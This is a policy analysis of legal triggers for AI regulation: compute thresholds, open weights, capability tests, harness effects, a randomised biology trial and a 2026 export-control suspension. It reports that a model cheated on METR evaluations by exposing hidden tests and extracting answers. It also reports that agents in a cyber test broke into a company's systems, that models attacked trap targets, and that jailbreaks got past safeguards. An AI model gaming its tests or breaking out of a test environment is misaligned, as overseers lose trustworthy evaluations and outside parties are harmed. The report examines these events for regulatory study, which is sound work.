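A model trained with a great deal of compute can also fall outside the law because of what it produces. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, announced Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers trained the largest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

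President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and Evo 2 used an estimated 22 times that many. The formula behind the estimate was worked out for transformers, and Evo 2 has a partly different design, but the estimate would have to be more than twenty times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. The order did not affect Evo 2's release, because President Trump had revoked it a month earlier.

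Evo 2 also far exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the EU's indicator of a general-purpose model, but it does not meet the indicator because it generates DNA sequences, not language or pictures. The European Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason more than it could with any other kind of output.

A model can be general-purpose without meeting the indicator, but Evo 2 is probably still outside the definition. Although it is arguably useful for many different tasks within biology, the Commission treats models of the weather and of physical systems as narrow. A model that works only with DNA would also presumably do badly in most of the four areas proposed in *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*. If Evo 2 is outside the definition, the Commission cannot designate it as having systemic risk either, because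 only general-purpose models can have that label.

The EU could add a threshold for biological models, as the US did. It would then have to name the subject in advance, which is one reason restricting papers was so difficult. Naming the subject is easier for biology, where people have worried about misuse for decades, than for a field whose dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, governments cannot regulate the model separately from the research. The weights are a working model that anyone can run and also a research result that other scientists can check, study and build on. The Arc Institute, for example, published Evo 2's weights along with its code and training data. Regulating models instead of papers was supposed to let research circulate freely while governments controlled its most powerful products, but blocking such a release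 would restrict publication, and allowing it would give up most control over the model.

EU law mostly encourages open release. The open-source exemption lifts the documentation duties, and a provider based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. The duties on copyright and training data remain, because people can learn little about either from the weights alone. Legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the design and information on use already provides much of the transparency the other duties are meant to achieve.

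The European Commission would refuse the exemption to a model whose licence requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. To qualify, a provider also may not charge for the model, offer it only on a website that carries advertising, or require users to buy support. The licence may restrict dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

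Because the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a provider that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them private. Some of these duties fit open models badly. A company can test a model before publishing it, but afterwards it can't monitor copies on other people's computers or fix a fault in all of them. Protecting the weights from theft also has little point once anyone can download them. The law doesn't forbid publishing the weights, but it might have that effect if withholding them were the only way a provider could meet its duty to mitigate a serious risk.

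In the United States, such a rule could run into the First Amendment, and courts have not settled whether weights are protected speech. The argument for protection begins with *Junger v. Daley*, in which a court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers share weights for similar reasons. But people can read source code, whereas no one can follow an argument by reading billions of numbers. Weights are also more obviously functional, since their main use is to make a program work.

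A court might treat model weights as protected speech and still allow some restrictions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government could make the same argument for restricting a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. The developer would reply that the restriction was a prior restraint on a scientific publication.

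American officials have so far mostly avoided the question. In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. In May, it said it would rescind the rule.

### Whether these boundaries are easier to draw

A boundary seems easier to draw around modified, merged and distilled models than around dangerous research. The one-third threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a company can tell from its own records whether a project reaches it, and the European Commission can change the fraction if it works badly. An official judging a paper has no comparable records. Large modifications are also far rarer than papers, and in 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold.

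A rule that excludes the teacher's compute is easy to follow, but it may exempt the most capable small models. Products built from several models are harder to regulate, because regulators can't tell from compute counts which part is responsible for a dangerous ability. For open-weight models, regulating the model has little advantage over restricting papers. Officials still have to judge the likely misuse before publication and can't reverse a mistake, although they can test the model first.

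An experiment like the one Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could show whether the one-third rule is roughly right. Researchers would modify a range of models using 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 percent of the original compute and measure how their behaviour changed. If dangerous abilities often rose sharply at 5 or 10 percent, the threshold would be much too high. Distilled models need a similar study that compares students with their teachers on specific dangerous tasks as well as on general tests.

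Researchers could test whether boundaries around models are easier to apply than boundaries around papers. Two groups of officials could separately classify the same 50 modified models, distilled models and agents, then the same 50 machine learning papers. If they agreed on 45 of the models and 30 of the papers, rules about models would be easier to apply consistently. The researchers would then have to check the classifications against later evidence of harm, because two groups can agree and both be wrong. For open weights in the United States, courts would still have to decide the constitutional question, even with good evidence on these points.

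## Can capability be measured well enough to trigger legal duties?

A capability threshold should cover the right models better than any other trigger, because it depends on the danger itself instead of a stand-in such as compute or spending. But it works only if someone can measure the capability reliably and early enough to act, and can tell developers in advance what standard applies.

### How to build a capability threshold

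AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies, so they have more experience with them than governments do. The companies start by naming a harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if it can write working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Anthropic separates chemical and biological threats by the type of weapon, with CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

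Testers then need tasks that represent the harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company was preparing for release that September. One was ExploitBench, in which a model writes attacks for known software flaws. Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. The company built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

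Next comes the pass mark. OpenAI's definitions don't include one, but a law might say that a model reaches the threshold if it can exploit at least half of the flaws in a test set. With n independent tasks and a true success rate p, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that exploited 12 of 20 flaws would score 60 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 21 points, so its true success rate could easily be below half. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require testing the model on about 370 flaws, and a tester might struggle to find that many recent, serious ones.

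Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Tests with safeguards on show what ordinary customers can do, while tests with them off show what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the protections. OpenAI's exploit scores for Astra come from the version it offers for advanced security work, not the default one. In separate tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A legal trigger should probably use the results without safeguards, for the same reason that the European Commission ignores safeguards when it decides which models pose systemic risk.

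### How scoring and set-up change the result

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, got three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of software tasks. METR sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

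GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
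|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If a law set a threshold of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it by the standard method and above it by the other two. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. For a law on cyberattacks, counting cheating as failure might also be a mistake, since a model that breaks into a hidden test suite has shown some of the skill that worries the regulator.

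METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement rather than a test result. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

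The software that connects a model to a test can matter as much as the scoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the test. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only what it had written in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

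| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 80 percent, the same model would fail every test in the middle column and pass every test in the right-hand one. The higher scores also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Even so, many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had made in its launch coverage.

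ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous. The Standard harness score is fairer for comparing companies, while the other score shows what a model can do with tools its developer designed for it. A regulator worried about danger should want the highest score anyone can get, because an attacker will use the best tools available. But someone may invent a better harness after a model has been tested. A model released below the threshold could then cross it without any change to its weights, so the law would need to require retesting.

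A model may also behave differently in a test from how it behaves in ordinary use.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, 25 days later, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

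Meanwhile, experts had set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but it isn't enough by itself to settle the classification. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI's public account describes detailed results for only a few. Another company with the same evidence could have asked for more tests before using the label. OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the tests and made the decision. It had reasons to favor either outcome, since a Critical label means delay and extra cost but also advertises the model's power.

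A law based on such judgements would have to specify how sure someone must be. Suppose that a duty costs d and would prevent harm h if the model really is dangerous. If p is the probability that it is, the duty is worthwhile when

p × h > d

If extra security costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion in harm, it is worth requiring when the probability of that harm exceeds 1 percent, so "cannot rule out" is a sensible standard. If the duty is a delay that costs $2.5 billion and would prevent the same harm, the probability has to exceed 50 percent, which is closer to "meets the threshold".

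OpenAI responded similarly. In August it tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls, before it was sure of the classification. It had already been planning for new models as though each might reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. When OpenAI named Astra Critical, it did not cancel the release, but decided that the safeguards were sufficient and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

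Legislators could copy this by requiring inexpensive precautions when a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability, and stricter ones when the evidence is stronger. An outside reviewer would need to check whether the ability can be ruled out, because otherwise the developer would decide when its own duties begin.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

A high test score matters to a regulator only if it means people could do more harm with the model. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, including questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

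The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They got safety training and the goal of each task but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

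The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

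Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.6. The models might have been slightly unhelpful or quite useful, but a very large average effect looks unlikely.

Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

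The trial is the largest of its kind, but it was too small to settle its main question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6 percent did. If the models had raised that rate to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the increase. The design also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attempt harder. On the other hand, a determined person might learn to use the models better than the participants, who had only four hours of training in using them. Of the participants with access to the models, 40 percent never uploaded an image.

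The result does not establish what current models can do. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and newer ones became available twice during the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about how much models help trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

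The trial gives regulators reason to distrust written biology tests as a measure of how much a model helps beginners. Relying on them could impose heavy legal duties on models that add little to an internet search. But randomised trials are too slow to trigger those duties. This one ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, whereas OpenAI classified Astra in less than a month. Trials would be more useful for checking, every year or two, whether the faster tests still predict anything.

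The ability to carry out cyberattacks is probably easier to measure. An attack that breaks out of a real, fully updated browser in a test would also work on other people's computers with the same browser. Attackers still have to choose a target and avoid detection, but the test includes much more of the harmful act than a written question about growing cells does.

### Danger during testing

Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold can't apply until there is a model to test, and by then the model may already be dangerous.

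In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyberattack test called ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach did not depend on anyone releasing a model. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the agents were more dangerous during the test than the same models were when ordinary customers used them, and a legal duty that began at release would have come too late.

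The testing method creates part of the danger, because testers learn most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are off and it has real hacking tools. Those are also the conditions in which a mistake in the test environment can do the most damage. OpenAI later simulated the same kind of test with traps that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the traps in 56 percent of tests. Astra, a more capable model, never did. A capability test alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this danger.

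OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training.

A law could require developers to have a secure test environment in place before anyone knows the test result. It could use training compute to identify which developers need one, or it could presume that a company's next model will be at least as capable as its last. Under that presumption, if the last model was High in cybersecurity, the developer would have to isolate the next one from the start of training and could relax the precautions if it turned out to be weaker. The presumption wouldn't cover a new company's first dangerous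 model, but it would have covered OpenAI in July, because the company had treated a model as High since February.

Outside testers who see a model only shortly before release can't fill this gap. METR points out that these testers can't tell whether models are learning to evade the developer's internal monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's systems.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

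In June 2026 the US government halted access to two AI models without citing any published capability threshold. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking abilities. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against cyber misuse. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

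Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither sets a capability level at which an AI model becomes subject to export controls.

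The technical concern seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and the government did not publish evidence that outsiders could check.

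Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to ask for the criteria and "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not name a threshold. He said that another part of the Commerce Department assessed models, and that this kind of letter did not need a review by other departments.

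President Trump had ordered a classified cyber benchmark ten days before the letter, and it was not due until August. Mayer Brown suggests the government could later publish a control stating which technical thresholds concern it, but no such thresholds were public in June.

A published capability threshold might not have prevented the dispute. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If that is true, officials already knew about the model's underlying ability. They lost confidence in its safeguards, and there was no agreed way to measure how well those worked. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks, including by how much capability they unlock and how broad the gain is, according to SecurityBrief.

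On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations and the scope of the restrictions, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reported that Lutnick explained in his letter that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic also added filters that it expected to block the jailbreak techniques 99.9 percent of the time, though CyberScoop noted that they would also flag harmless coding requests more often.

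Discretion let the government act within three days of a public release, on a problem that no fixed test had been designed to catch. Kessler argued that companies now know his agency can limit the spread of a model if they ignore the voluntary process. But a developer could not have predicted what would lead to a suspension, or known afterwards what score would end it. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

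Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the government was treating Anthropic like other companies. The two had fallen out earlier that year over military uses of the company's models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that officials had singled the company out, and argues that public guidance could end that speculation. With a published threshold, people could at least have asked whether rival models had also crossed it.

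### Secret tests and public rules

A regulator has good reason to keep test questions secret, because public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. A developer could also train a model to fail those questions while keeping the dangerous ability. OpenAI's worry about ExploitBench shows that even a company testing its own model may not trust a public benchmark.

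Developers still need to know the rule, and a regulator can publish most of it without revealing the questions. It could publish the harm it is worried about, the type of task, the pass mark, the harness, and how it treats cheating, along with some old questions for practice. ARC Prize already does roughly this. Anyone can play some of its games, and its testing software and policy are public, but its official scores come from a semi-private set. De Mooy similarly proposes publishing the American benchmark's threshold and classifying its tests.

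Publishing the threshold score lets a developer aim just below it. This still serves the law's purpose if the tests can detect a model that deliberately underperforms, because the developer then has to keep the model's real hacking ability under the limit. Keeping the threshold secret as well adds little protection and makes it harder for a developer to plan a release or challenge a mistake.

Secret tests require people to trust whoever runs them, and the American testing centre is in a weak position to earn that trust. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small office in the Commerce Department with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White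 House office. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear politics could affect its findings. An independent panel with security clearance could check the secret tests and hear appeals from developers.

### What better evidence would look like

The most useful experiment would be to have two independent teams test the same ten models for skill at cyberattacks, using the same published rules but separate secret tasks. If the teams put nine or ten of the models on the same side of the threshold, the measurement is probably reliable enough to trigger serious duties. If they disagree about three or four, a law should use the result only to require light precautions, such as more testing. Some of the models should be close to the threshold, since agreement about very weak and very strong ones would prove little.

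For biology, researchers would need to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, at the usual significance level, they would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025. They could use fewer if they gave participants more time and more of them finished. They should also include several models of different ability and run each on the standard written tests, to see whether models with higher scores help people more in the laboratory.

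Developers already save copies of a model at intervals during training. They could test these copies in a secure environment to show how early dangerous abilities appear and whether results halfway through training predict the final classification. If they usually do, a capability threshold can apply before the model is finished. If abilities often appear late, or only after the model gets better tools, the law will have to rely on compute or the developer's previous models to decide who takes precautions first.
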